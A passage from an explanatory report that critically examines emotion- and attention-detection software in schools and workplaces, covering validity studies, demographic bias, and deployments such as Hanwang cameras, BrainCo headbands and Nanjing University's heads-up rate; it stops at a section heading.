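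The students also filled in questionnaires after each lesson. In grade 8, the raters' scores correlated with the students' answers at .26 to .35. In grade 12, the correlations were between −.14 and −.01, which shows no detectable relation. The software was most accurate in grade 12, where its labels were least related to the students' own accounts. Sümer and colleagues remark that most pupils learn to hide their disengagement, and grade 12 students have had years to learn this. The researchers think such software could be useful in research on teaching, but they strongly oppose using it to monitor real classrooms or to evaluate students or teachers.

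### Two detectors with the same name

If observers and students disagree, a detector's output should depend on whose judgments it was trained on. Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues tested this in *Says Who?* (2024) with 124 middle-school students who played Crystal Island, a game about investigating a disease outbreak. BROMP observers coded the students during play, and a character in the game texted them at certain milestones to ask how they felt.

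Observers recorded engaged concentration in 82 percent of their observations and boredom in 5 percent. The students called themselves focused in 29 percent of their answers and bored in 32 percent. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the students answered the game's question at particular points while the observers went round the room continuously. But the researchers say earlier studies also found much more boredom in self-reports than in classroom observations.

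The researchers then trained two sets of detectors on the same game logs, one with the observers' labels and one with the students'. The two concentration detectors looked equally accurate, each with an AUC of .67, but their outputs correlated at only .20 when run on the same 15,964 clips of 20 seconds. The two boredom detectors correlated at .09, and the one trained on self-reports correlated more strongly (.17) with the *confusion* detector trained on observers' labels. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the self-report detectors were trained on fewer than 550 answers. Still, a school using a boredom detector would get quite different warnings depending on whether observers or students had supplied the labels.

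Zambrano and colleagues argue that observers' labels and self-reports are both useful, rather than concluding that one source is wrong. A student may feel bored while working steadily, or look confused and describe it as boredom because she has given up. Other measures gave their view some support. Students whom the observer-based detector rated as more bored learned less (correlation −.39), while those whom the self-report detector rated as more bored had less confidence in their ability at science (−.29). The self-report detector's boredom ratings were also negatively correlated with learning (−.23), but not significantly. Only 46 students had usable learning scores, too few to establish that the two detectors differ in this respect. Neither concentration detector was significantly related to learning.

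Even an accurate measure of engagement is unlikely to correlate very strongly with learning. Booth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which boredom correlated with academic success at −.24. A study needs about 130 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and the comparisons with learning described above used between 21 and 52. They are therefore weak evidence about the detectors, whether they failed to find a relation or, occasionally, found one.

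### Learning from questionnaires

Some camera systems have matched students' own reports reasonably well. Sümer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated their engagement every two minutes during a writing task. Software that used their facial movements and a heart rate estimated from the video reached an AUC of .76. The participants sat alone at a screen, where engagement is much easier to detect by camera than in a classroom.

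*A Multi-Modal Classroom Engagement Assessment and Seating Optimization Framework* (Xie, Yang and Liu, 2026) describes SetEasy, a system that attempts the harder setting with many more sensors. For four weeks, 23 high-school students in southern China wore wristbands that measured pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement. A camera counted actions such as raising a hand or dozing, and another device recorded noise and carbon dioxide. After each class, the students answered five questions, including whether they had only pretended to participate. Asking about pretense is an advantage over observers' ratings, because observers can mistake pretending for engagement.

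The system predicts the average questionnaire score on a scale from 1 to 5, with a typical error (root-mean-square error) of 0.53. That sounds small, but it means little without knowing how much the scores vary. A program that gave everyone the average score would have an error equal to the standard deviation, so

*share of variation explained* = 1 − (0.53 / standard deviation)²

The article doesn't report the standard deviation. The system would explain half of the variation if the standard deviation were 0.75, but only 7 percent if it were 0.55, which is barely better than giving everyone the same score.

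SetEasy also uses its predictions to reassign seats, and Xie and colleagues report that average engagement rose from 0.30 to 0.70. Those figures are not on the questionnaire's scale and appear to be the system's own scores. A program that assigns seats to get the best predicted engagement and then reports those predictions will usually show an improvement. The study had no comparison class and did not test learning. The article puts the gain at about 45 percent in one place and over 130 percent in another.

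### Cameras and log files

When students learn on a computer, the software already records every click, answer and pause. A technique called engagement tracing uses the speed and accuracy of answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is disengaged on 10 percent of questions, and that she answers within three seconds on 60 percent of those but on only 5 percent of the rest. Then a three-second answer means a 57 percent chance that she is disengaged:

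(.10 × .60) / (.10 × .60 + .90 × .05) = .57

If she also gets an easy question wrong, the probability rises further. One fast answer is weak evidence, since she may know the material, but a run of fast wrong answers is hard to explain any other way.

Log-based detectors can be compared roughly with cameras, because Bosch and colleagues and Zambrano and colleagues both used BROMP labels with students of similar age playing educational games. These are the AUCs:

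| State | Face and body movement (Bosch and colleagues) | Game logs (Zambrano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | .68 | .67 |
| Boredom | .61 | .80 |
| Confusion | .65 | .67 |
| Frustration | .63 | .70 |
| Delight | .87 | .75 |

The games and students differed, so small differences in performance aren't meaningful. But the camera was clearly better only at detecting delight, which shows in the face. For engagement, it had no apparent advantage over the logs that the game collects anyway. Logs also still work when a student covers her mouth, and using them doesn't require a school to film children.

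The main drawback of these detectors is that each is built for one program. The Crystal Island detectors rely on details such as how long a student spends testing hypotheses or which building her character is in, none of which exist in an algebra tutor. A face detector can at least run on any laptop, although it would still need testing in each new setting.

Logs are especially useful for detecting students who game a tutoring system, for instance by asking for hints until the program reveals the answer. Gaming is a pattern of actions, so a person can replay the log and check whether the detector was right. The student's motive is less certain. She might click through to the solution to study it as a worked example, and the log would show that only if she then spent time reading it.

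Gaming is also a narrow part of disengagement. A student who reads a page carefully for five minutes and one who leaves the room for five minutes can produce the same log. A camera could easily distinguish these two, but it would be much harder to detect from video that a third student, sitting in front of the page, is thinking about something else.

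## Whether the systems read all groups of people equally well

A detector with high average accuracy can still be wrong much more often about some groups of people than others. Psychologists say a measure has measurement invariance when a score means the same thing whoever receives it. Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) point out in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* that comparisons between groups are hard to interpret if software judges the same expression differently in each.

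### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a classroom tool labels a student "frustrated" whenever a frown score crosses a fixed threshold. Students in groups A and B are frustrated equally often, in 20 of every 100 moments, and frown in 60 percent of those moments. The rest of the time they are concentrating. Group A frowns in 5 percent of the concentrating moments and group B in 30 percent. With these invented numbers, 100 moments look like this:

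| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated and frowning | 12 | 12 |
| Concentrating and frowning | 4 | 24 |
| All "frustrated" labels | 16 | 36 |
| Share of those labels that are right | 75% | 33% |
| Moments judged correctly | 88% | 68% |

If group B makes up a tenth of the school, the tool is 86 percent accurate overall. Its dashboard shows group B as frustrated more than twice as often as group A, although the two groups are frustrated equally often. The camera has detected every frown correctly, but a frown is weaker evidence of frustration in group B. A higher threshold for group B would remove some false alarms, but it would also miss more students who really are frustrated. To apply that threshold, the school would have to sort its students into groups.

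### Basketball players and later audits by race

In the best-known audit, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Her summary in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, reports that Face++ rated Black players' faces as twice as angry as white players' on average, and that Microsoft's service rated them as three times as contemptuous.

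Some of that gap could reflect real differences in expression, so comparing players who smiled equally is more informative. Face++ still scored the Black players as angrier. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as their smiles widened.

A later audit, *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025), found a similar pattern in research models. It tested two models on a large photo collection in which annotators had recorded each person's apparent race, then examined samples of the faces that the models had labeled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Among the white faces with these labels, 23 percent were smiling and 33 percent were neutral, a total of about 56 percent. Among the Black faces, 33 percent were smiling and 51 percent were neutral,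 a total of about 84 percent. The figures for East Asian and Indian faces were close to those for Black faces.

Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model's negative labels would be false equally often for both groups, which isn't quite right. If Black people in the collection frowned less often, a larger share of their negative labels would be false even if the models misread smiles equally often in both groups. But the audit does show that negative labels in this collection were less likely to be correct for Black faces.

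The same problem occurs with written language. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English. Three African American annotators who speak the dialect supplied the reference labels for that half. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly labeled as angry 25 percent of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60 percent of those in the dialect. Its predictions were more closely tied to profanity than the annotators' labels were. Three annotators can't represent everyone who speaks the dialect, and nobody asked the writers what they had felt. Still, an employer who scans messages for anger is likely to get many more false alarms about some employees than others.

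Audits of more recent general-purpose models have mostly tested related tasks. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) changed the gender of people in written captions and reports that language models reproduce human gender biases when they infer emotions. The models tested included GPT-5. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked vision-language models whether the person in a photograph had traits such as being affectionate, and the probability of a "yes" varied with skin tone. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, found much larger gaps by age, gender and language when models processed sound than pictures, but did not test emotion. These results are reason to suspect that current models read emotion differently in the faces of different races, but they don't measure it.

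Choosing the most accurate model does not reliably avoid bias. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) compared seven models and found the most bias in two newer designs, ViT and CLIP, which were often at least as accurate as the others.

### Biased labels and missed movements

A system can treat groups unequally because annotators labeled the same expression differently in its training data, or because the software detects facial movements less well in some faces. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, found a way to separate these causes. They first checked OpenFace, a free program that detects facial movements (called action units), against expert coders on 24,600 photographs. It detected raised cheeks and raised lip corners about equally well in men and women.

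They then used OpenFace to find men and women with the same movements in several photo collections. In the hand-labeled part of AffectNet, a collection of faces from the web, annotators had labeled 86 percent of the women with both movements as happy, but only 78 percent of the men. They had also labeled men as angry more often than women with matching movements. Two sets of laboratory photographs showed no such bias, though they were much smaller.

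A model trained on biased labels learned the bias. On test photographs in which 36 percent of each sex were happy, it labeled 39 percent of the women and 33 percent of the men happy. When Chen and Joo changed the training labels so that women and men with the same facial movements were labeled happy at equal rates, the gap almost disappeared.

They found no systematic racial bias in the labels, but most of the faces were white, so the check was weak. There are good reasons to expect such bias. *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* cites studies in which observers were more likely to misread Black people as angry. The problem extends beyond Western annotators. *Implicit Racial Attitudes Influence Perceived Emotional Intensity on Other-Race Faces* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that Chinese participants' attitudes toward white people affected how intense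 white people's expressions seemed to them.

Detection of facial movements seems to vary more by race and age than by sex. *Towards Fair Affective Robotics* (2021) reports that a standard action-unit detector scored about .95 for fairness across sexes and .86 across races, where higher is more equal. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* found that the movements FaceReader reported were somewhat more often correct for younger faces than for older ones.

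### Expressions across cultures

Li, Yeh and Huang tested whether FaceReader's separate model for East Asian faces makes it as accurate on them as on Western faces. They used posed photographs on which at least 90 percent of human raters agreed. FaceReader was 99.6 percent accurate on two Western sets and 89 percent on two Taiwanese sets, even with the East Asian model. It did well on happy and surprised faces from both regions, but recognized only 65 percent of the angry Taiwanese faces, compared with 98 percent of the angry Western ones. DeepFace, a free program, was 87 percent accurate on the Western sets and 77 percent on the Taiwanese sets. It also failed to process nine images, all from one Taiwanese set, which the researchers excluded instead of counting as errors.

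Race probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Only the Taiwanese sets included older adults, and FaceReader was 77 percent accurate on older faces and 92 percent on younger ones. Comparing only younger faces shrinks the difference between the regions from about 11 percentage points to 8. FaceReader also scored 93 percent on one Taiwanese set and 78 percent on the other, so its accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of photographs.

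Tests of human observers have the same weakness. In *The Development of Emotion Recognition Skills from Childhood to Adolescence*, young people recognized anger on 93 percent of white faces but only 68 percent of Asian ones. They recognized it on 78 percent of Asian women's faces and 58 percent of Asian men's, but among Latino faces, the men's were easier to read. These differences may reflect the individuals who posed as much as their ethnic groups. *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database* found no significant difference by ethnicity in how accurately raters identified smiling and neutral faces.

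Researchers who believe that expressions are largely universal can point to results like this one. In the studies Barrett cites, non-Western participants still chose the expected emotion far more often than chance, and the 2024 analysis of reaction videos found shared dimensions of expression across several regions. If these researchers are right, there are real signals for software trained in one country to detect in another, and its errors come mostly from unfamiliar faces and can be corrected.

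That may well be right about recognizable expressions, but it doesn't make a reading equally valid everywhere. Basic-emotion theory itself includes display rules, and *Not in My Face* (Mattioli and Cabitza, 2024) lists these among the ways cultures differ, along with how people rate intensity and name emotions. Suppose students in two countries share the same angry face, but in one country they learn never to show it to a teacher. Software that recognizes the face perfectly will miss more anger there. It could then rank that country's classrooms as calmer, and a test on posed photographs would not reveal the mistake.

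### Autism, disability and covered faces

In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used facial motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. Each participant repeatedly posed anger, happiness and sadness, both silently and while speaking a set sentence, for a total of 4,896 recordings. The researchers transferred the movements to a standard avatar face so that differences in face shape would not distort the comparison. They also accounted for alexithymia, a difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings that is common among autistic people.

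To show anger, the autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows. Their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes, and for sadness they tended to raise the upper lip more. Many systems rely on the movements that were weaker. According to Bishay and colleagues, AFFDEX 2.0 calculates anger from a lowered brow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips, so a person who signals anger with less brow movement would tend to get a lower score. Keating and colleagues did not test any software, though, and they studied posed expressions, which may differ from spontaneous ones. Their results are also group averages, so a teacher can't use them to determine how a particular autistic student looks when angry.

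One small test suggests that even detecting facial movements is difficult for these systems. *Hugging Rain Man* (2024) compared two free programs with expert coders on about 10,000 video frames of seven autistic children. The programs' average F1 score was around 0.3 out of 1, although the experts agreed well with each other. The programs' training data came mostly from adults, and the experts had chosen the most expressive parts of each video. The test had no comparison group of non-autistic children, so it can't show how much of the programs' poor performance was due to autism.

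There is very little direct evidence on how well these systems read people with ADHD, facial paralysis or blindness, so most predictions have to be inferred from how the systems work. AFFDEX 2.0 estimates attention from how far the head turns to the left or right. A blind student who turns an ear toward the speaker to listen would therefore get a lower attention score. A student with ADHD who moves around a lot may also get a low score, whether or not she is following the lesson. The toolkit defines a smirk as an asymmetric movement of the lip corner, so it could mistake a sincere smile for a smirk in a person with one-sided facial paralysis.

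Glasses do not always cause problems. They interfered with the webcam prototype of Sharma and colleagues, but in Affectiva's own tests AFFDEX 2.0 did slightly better on people with glasses than on people without. Masks and veils are harder to handle, because no training method can recover a mouth movement that the camera did not record. Even small pieces of tape seemed to disrupt FaceReader in the experiment with dog pictures. When a face is covered, a system can either report that it has no reading or guess from the visible parts. Reporting no reading does not help the student if the school counts missing data as disengagement.

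### What more diverse training data can fix

The usual remedy for unequal performance is to train on a wider range of people. AFFDEX's developers, for example, built and tested version 2.0 on about 55,000 videos from more than 90 countries, with facial movements marked by trained coders. The table shows how well the system detects those movements, measured as AUC multiplied by 100.

| Group | AFFDEX 1.0 | AFFDEX 2.0 |
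|---|---|---|
| African | 77 | 86 |
| South Asian | 76 | 84 |
| East Asian | 84 | 87 |
| Caucasian | 83 | 87 |
| Latin | 83 | 85 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 88 | 89 |
| Aged 65 and over | 65 | 71 |

The gaps between ethnic groups nearly closed, but the gap for older people remained large. The vendor ran the test itself and also changed the type of model, so diverse data may not explain all of the improvement. Still, more examples ought to reduce errors such as missed movements.

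Balancing the races in a training set works less reliably when the labels are emotions. In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) varied the share of one race in the sets they used to train models. With a small collection of posed children's faces, the F1 score for that race rose by 27 points on average as the set approached balance. With a larger and more varied sample from AffectNet, the score stayed around 55 percent whatever the mix, and the fairness measures did not improve. Software had estimated the races in AffectNet, which may have made that result less clear. Fan and colleagues also suggest that biased annotation could be responsible. If so, adding more faces with similarly biased labels would not fix the problem.

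Chen and Joo's experiment showed that better labels can help, but buyers are unlikely to notice when the labels are bad. In an experiment described by Penn State, participants generally did not notice that every happy face in a training set was white and every unhappy face was Black.

A frown would still mean different things in groups A and B even if the software were trained on unlimited, perfectly labeled data. With that data, the software could better estimate that a frowning student has a 33 percent chance of being frustrated in group B and a 75 percent chance in group A, so it could stop labeling every frowning student in group B as frustrated. To identify the third who are frustrated, it would need another sign that distinguishes frustration from concentration. If those students show no such sign, more pictures of their faces would not provide one.

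## What is known of the systems used in classrooms

In 2017, a business school in Paris ran eye-tracking and facial-expression software on its online classes and notified the student and the professor when a student seemed inattentive. The case appears in *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group that wants emotion recognition banned everywhere. Most public information about school systems comes from critics like EPIC, journalists, or the people who built the software. Independent accuracy tests are rare, and vendors seldom publish error rates.

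Some schools bought these systems and used them on whole classes, others tried a few free devices, and some projects never got beyond a prototype.

| System | Stage | What it reads | Who sees the result | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision cameras, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School | In use from 2018 | Posture and facial expression | The whole school, on public screens | Stopped scoring expressions by 2019 |
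| Hanwang Class Care System, China | Subsidized pilot in seven schools | Behavior, from one photo a second | Teachers and parents | Company's cameras in hundreds of classrooms in 2019 |
| BrainCo headbands, Jinhua | Pilot with 50 donated devices | Electrical activity of the brain | Teachers, classmates and parents | Suspended in October 2019 |
| 4 Little Trees, Hong Kong | Sold to schools | Facial movement, answer times and marks | Teachers | In 83 schools in early 2021 |
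| Intel and Classroom Technologies | Proof of concept | Face and current exercise | Teachers | No near-term plan to sell it in 2022 |
| Nanjing University cameras | Reportedly installed in 113 rooms | Raised heads and attendance | The university | Stopped counting raised heads by November 2026 |
| SCASED, Soroti University, Uganda | Prototype | Face | Instructors | Tried live only on a small scale in 2026 |

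### Attention to two decimal places

Hanwang's software sorts each student's behavior into listening, answering questions, writing, interacting with other students, or sleeping, and produces a weekly score. In Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom*, general manager Zhang Haopeng shows a reporter one boy's results. According to the software, the boy had focused for 94.08 percent of class time, compared with 84.64 percent for his year group, and had answered one question in English class. Zhang said that "maybe his parents and teacher should do something".

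The decimals reflect the number of photos. A Hanwang technician boasted that his company takes 2,400 in a 40-minute lesson, while its competitor Hikvision takes 80. If a student is in the "listening" posture 90 percent of the time, the typical sampling error is about 3 percentage points with 80 photos and 0.6 points with 2,400 (somewhat more in practice, since posture often stays the same from one second to the next). But a student who daydreams while facing the blackboard counts as focused in every photo, and taking more photos doesn't correct that.

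According to EPIC, one Chinese firm combines emotion recognition with academic results and has a category, the "falsely earnest type", for students who listen attentively but still get bad grades. The firm could have treated the poor grades as evidence that its system had misread these students' attention, but it attributed the mismatch to a fault in the students.

Teachers at Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing, one of the pilot schools, seldom used the Hanwang reports. One teacher, Guo Yuzhuo, was impressed by the system but wanted to know what the numbers meant. The principal, Wang Peidong, called it "not very useful" and said he had allowed the experiment because Zhang was a former pupil and the school didn't have to pay. Joining a free pilot is therefore weak evidence that a school found the readings accurate. The school had not told its 3,300 students about the system. Zhang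 said that students at other schools did know about it and "hate it." At one school in Inner Mongolia, students unplugged the cameras before their final exams.

Moon's *Pay attention at the back* reports a bolder claim by Ni Ziyuan, head teacher of Hangzhou No. 11, who said the school's Hikvision system showed "whose mind is wandering". In Hutt and colleagues' live test, even detectors with eye trackers barely beat chance at detecting mind wandering, so a camera that scans a whole class every 30 seconds is very unlikely to detect it. One student told Sixth Tone that his classmates no longer dared to nap or yawn because a screen on the wall displayed their scores, and that they spent the breaks asleep on their desks.

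By 2019 the school had stopped scoring facial expressions. In Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019), the vice principal says that students now get a negative score only for lying on the desk. Anyone can check the photo to see whether a student was lying on the desk, but she might have been ill rather than bored.

### Nanjing University's heads-up rate

China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) describes a similar retreat in China in November 2026, after a screenshot from Nanjing University spread online. The screenshot showed a lecture with 159 expected students, 95 of them present, and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63 percent, which means 88 of the 95 had their heads raised.

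The rate leaves out the 64 absent students, who were probably less keen than those who came. If 20 of them had come and looked at their phones throughout, the rate would have fallen to 77 percent, even though the other students would have been listening just as much. A lecturer can therefore score higher when bored students skip class than when they attend.

A raised head is also a poor sign of attention, and the blogger Ye Kefei calls using it as one in a university "patently absurd" (translated by China Digital Times). Teachers made the same point under pseudonyms in the China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) article *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026). Liu Han, who teaches philosophy, estimated that about 10 percent of the students in his own classes had their heads up. This didn't worry him, because the most loved teachers when he was a student had done no better.

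Universities counted raised heads before they had software to do it. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and the heads-up rate make up 30 percent of the assessment of teaching quality. Software can make the count cheaper and more consistent, but nobody seems to have validated the heads-up rate as a proxy.

The university's purchase terms, for a system costing more than 31 million yuan, required face detection and automatic calculation of the heads-up rate. On November 4 the university said that it no longer collected heads-up data, that attendance would not affect grades, and that the system did not recognize faces without authorization, according to Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026). It still planned to test automatic attendance counts, which can at least be checked by calling the roll. In one of Liu Han's classes, an electronic sign-in showed three students missing,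 but an inspector who called the roll found that ten were.

China Newsweek names three other universities that use AI to inspect lessons, and Caixin found that several universities had adopted such systems. A purchase document shows what a buyer asked for, but staff may use the system differently. A professor at a university in Shaanxi said that its cameras covered every multimedia classroom but that the university did not use the data to decide grades, pay or promotion. Liu Han said his university's system could spot a student holding a phone sideways to play a game but could not tell whether a student with a laptop was taking notes.

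### The headbands in Jinhua

At Xiaoshun primary school in Jinhua, children wore headbands with three electrodes, and software turned the signals into an attention score. In one exercise, each child's score drove a rocket on a screen in front of the class. Zhang Yiwei, a teacher interviewed for *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* (Wang, Shen and Tai, 2019), said her pupils answered much more loudly with the headbands on. After half a semester, her class had risen two places in the test ranking of the school's fourth-grade classes.

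A class could easily rise two places by luck. If a year group had six classes (an assumed number) and each ranking were a random shuffle, a given class would rise by two or more places 28 percent of the time. Real rankings vary less, so the rise may not be luck, but Zhang's account of how the headbands worked could be true even if they didn't measure attention. She said that pupils "feel as if they are being monitored" and so read louder. A dummy headband might have had the same effect, and a trial with dummies could have tested this.

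BrainCo's founder also reported better grades and less time spent on homework, but the company had not published these results in an academic journal when The Independent covered his claims in *Chinese schools scanning children's brains to see if they are concentrating*. EEG is not obviously a better guide to attention than a camera, since most of the EEG models that Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested for mind wandering did only slightly better than chance on new people.

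Accounts differ on who saw the scores. According to Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students*, BrainCo said teachers could see only the class average during lessons. But a sixth-grader, Yang Zhenxuan, told Wang and colleagues that the school sometimes sent reports to his parents, who rolled their eyes or made him face the wall and reflect on his mistakes when his concentration looked low. He also said his grades had improved. Other pupils found the headbands uncomfortable and distracting.

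Local authorities suspended use of the headbands on October 31, 2019, according to Quartz. They acted because of a public outcry about privacy. Neither the suspension nor the earlier use of the 50 donated headbands shows whether the devices measured attention accurately. BrainCo had told the press that the headbands trained concentration and did not monitor it. BrainCo (2025) now also advertises FocusXin, a system for children that reads brain signals, as a training tool.

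### Products for online lessons

4 Little Trees comes closest to an AI tutor that reads emotions. Students do homework and tests on the platform while software tracks points on their faces to identify emotions such as happiness, sadness and fear. The program adapts exercises to each student, reports on strengths, weaknesses and motivation, and forecasts grades. Its founder, Viola Lam, told CNN (2021) that the emotion recognition was 85 percent accurate and that students who had learned with the platform did 10 percent better in exams.

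Neither figure proves much without more detail. An accuracy of 85 percent could mean that the system agreed with annotators on posed pictures or with children's own reports, which would be much harder to achieve. The exam result, if it holds up, could come from exercises that target gaps in each student's knowledge, which do not require a camera. To measure what the emotion reading contributes, the company would have to compare students who used the same platform with the camera on and off. Ka Tim Chu, a vice principal who used the product, valued the way it created and marked personalized work, a benefit that does not depend on accurate emotion labels.

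Intel's tool was meant to detect boredom, distraction or confusion, states that matter for teaching, from a student's face and information about the current exercise. Classroom Technologies planned to test it in Class, its software for lessons on Zoom. According to Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022), Intel made the labels by having psychologists watch videos of students and categorize the emotions they saw. The researchers kept the examples on which at least two of three psychologists agreed.

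That rule is less strict than it sounds. Three people who chose at random among four labels would produce at least two matching answers 62.5 percent of the time:

1 − (4 × 3 × 2) / 4³ = .625

The rule also drops the most ambiguous moments, which a tool in a live lesson still has to handle. An Intel researcher said that she found the differences between states hard to see. Her colleague Sinem Aslan told Protocol that the team had not assessed whether the models reflected students' actual emotions, but had asked how far a teacher could trust them. Teachers' trust is worth studying, but it does not show whether the models are accurate. Intel was fairly open about the limits and called the partnership a research project.

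### Newer prototypes and a field test

Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues (2026) built SCASED, a system that marks students present by face recognition and then labels them engaged, bored, confused or frustrated. Their paper, *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement*, reports an accuracy of 89.5 percent in a test on recorded clips rather than on students in a lecture hall.

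The test was too easy. The researchers took ten frames from each of 138 clips in DAiSEE, a collection whose crowdsourced labels other groups have criticized, and then divided the frames, not the clips, between training and testing. With a random division, about eight of the ten frames from a typical clip end up in the training set. For almost every test frame, the training set therefore included frames of the same student from the same few seconds, so the model could score well by recognizing the clip.

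The labels are another problem. Each clip was labeled with the state its annotators had rated highest. In four of the five examples the article prints, boredom and engagement were tied, and all four clips were labeled "boredom".

*Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera system in three Vietnamese schools. The system classifies the emotions on up to 50 faces at once and combines them into one score for the class, which matched experts' labels of the class's state 88 percent of the time. Each emotion has a weight, from 0.5 for neutral to 0.9 for fear, with happy at 0.7. The system labels a class "attentive listening" if it scores below 0.58 and "disengaged" if it scores 0.64 or more.

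These weights have an odd consequence. Leaving aside some smoothing and a small correction, a class in which 70 percent of the faces look happy and the rest neutral scores

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

and is therefore "disengaged", while a room full of blank faces is as attentive as a class can be. Yet when the researchers interpret one recorded lesson, they take a stretch of mostly happy faces as a sign of an engaging activity.

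In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of the four states, the states appear to come from the scores themselves. That would guarantee the clear separation between the states' scores, which they also present as a finding. The ranges meet almost exactly at the cutoffs. Attentive classes, for example, run from 0.501 to 0.579, and the next state starts at 0.580. If experts had assigned the states and the system had disagreed with them in 12 percent of cases, some scores would fall on the wrong side of a cutoff.

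Another project runs inside Moodle, a common platform for online courses, and analyzes emotions on the student's own device, which protects privacy better than sending video to a server. *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Luján-Mora, 2025) reports a precision of 87 percent, a 15 percent rise in participation and a 12 percent improvement in average academic performance. As with 4 Little Trees, these gains support the emotion readings only if similar students who used the same course without them gained less.

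### Alarms for cheating and aggression

Remote proctoring software monitors students during online exams. According to EPIC, about half a dozen American companies claim that their software can accurately detect and prevent cheating. One product, Respondus, stops students from switching tabs and analyzes video for head movements away from the screen and for body movements it classifies as suspicious. Professors can view the recordings.

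A recording can confirm that a student looked away, but seldom why. A student looking up to remember a formula makes the same movement as one reading notes hidden on the ceiling. Honest students also far outnumber cheats in most exams, so most of the software's flags could be false, as with alarms for rare lapses in driving. A university can't work out what share of flags are false unless the vendor reports how often its software flags honest students.

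EPIC argues that disabled and neurodivergent students are falsely flagged more often because a condition can affect how a person looks, moves or copes with anxiety. This is plausible given how the software works, but EPIC gives no rates. It also cites a case in which proctoring software repeatedly told a Black student to shine more light on her face, then shut her out of an exam because it could not verify her identity. That was a failure of face recognition, which has to work before the software can read attention.

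Schools in the United States have also installed microphones that are supposed to detect aggression, one of the few products that outsiders have tested. In 2019, the nonprofit news organization ProPublica found that cheering, loud laughter and coughing set off one such detector, which its makers had trained in a Dutch pub district.

### Thirty faces at once

Vendors have a reasonable reply to much of this. Zhang of Hanwang says that teachers notice the smartest and the naughtiest pupils and overlook the average ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite research suggesting that teachers of large classes often miss the emotional states of more than 60 percent of their students at any one moment. Even a mediocre detector might help a teacher who can't see a student at all. It could prompt her to walk to the back of the room, and a wrong prompt would waste half a minute.

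Software that reads attention and emotion is most useful when the teacher can't see students well, such as in a video lesson with rows of tiny faces. In an ordinary classroom, it is most reliable at detecting what a teacher can also see. Wang Peidong asked whether a teacher on a podium really "needs AI to tell her if a student is sleeping". Neither a teacher nor a camera can easily see confusion behind a blank face. The argument for using the software also assumes that errors do little harm, but a boy in Jinhua was made to face the wall by his parents after one.

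Some teachers have found the tools useful. According to a document that Intel supplied, one teacher who tried its system in a physical classroom said it helped to "catch some emotional challenges" that would otherwise have come as a surprise. *Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology* (2019) reports that a teacher using such a tool gave students more support and that the students were less bored, but the study followed only one teacher in two classrooms. In the Vietnamese schools, administrators rated the system 4.8 out of 5, teachers 4.7, parents 4.5 and students 4.3. People can like a tool that is often wrong, particularly if they rarely learn of its errors. Participants in the Kokoro Sensor experiment readily agreed with labels they had just been shown.

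Angela Dancey, who teaches first-year English at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Protocol that she would refuse to use Intel's system. She agrees that faces don't tell her much, since undergraduates rarely show when they haven't understood. So at the end of a lecture or discussion she asks them to write down what they still find least clear, and the class goes over it.

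## What is known of the systems used in workplaces

Employers use software that reads attention and emotion to prevent crashes, coach staff, choose whom to hire and watch for unhappiness. As in the tests of attention detection, the evidence tends to be better for visible targets, such as a driver's closed eyes, than for hidden ones, such as a team's morale.

| Use | What the software infers | Decision it can feed | Outcome that could check it |
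|---|---|---|---|
| Driver cameras | Drowsiness from the eyelids, distraction from gaze or a phone in the hand | A warning, a call from the dispatcher, coaching or discipline | Crashes |
| Voice analysis of service calls | Empathy or friendliness from tone and wording | Prompts, coaching and staff ratings | Customer ratings |
| Video interviews | Personality or suitability from face, voice and answers | Who reaches the next round | Later job performance |
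| Meeting analysis | Interest or impatience from faces and voices | Feedback to participants or managers | Participants' own accounts |
| Wearables and sensors | Stress from heart rate and breathing | Breaks and workload | Reported strain, sick leave |
| Chat analysis | Mood or bullying from messages | An inquiry by managers or the personnel department | Surveys, complaints, staff turnover |

### Patents, vendors and actual users

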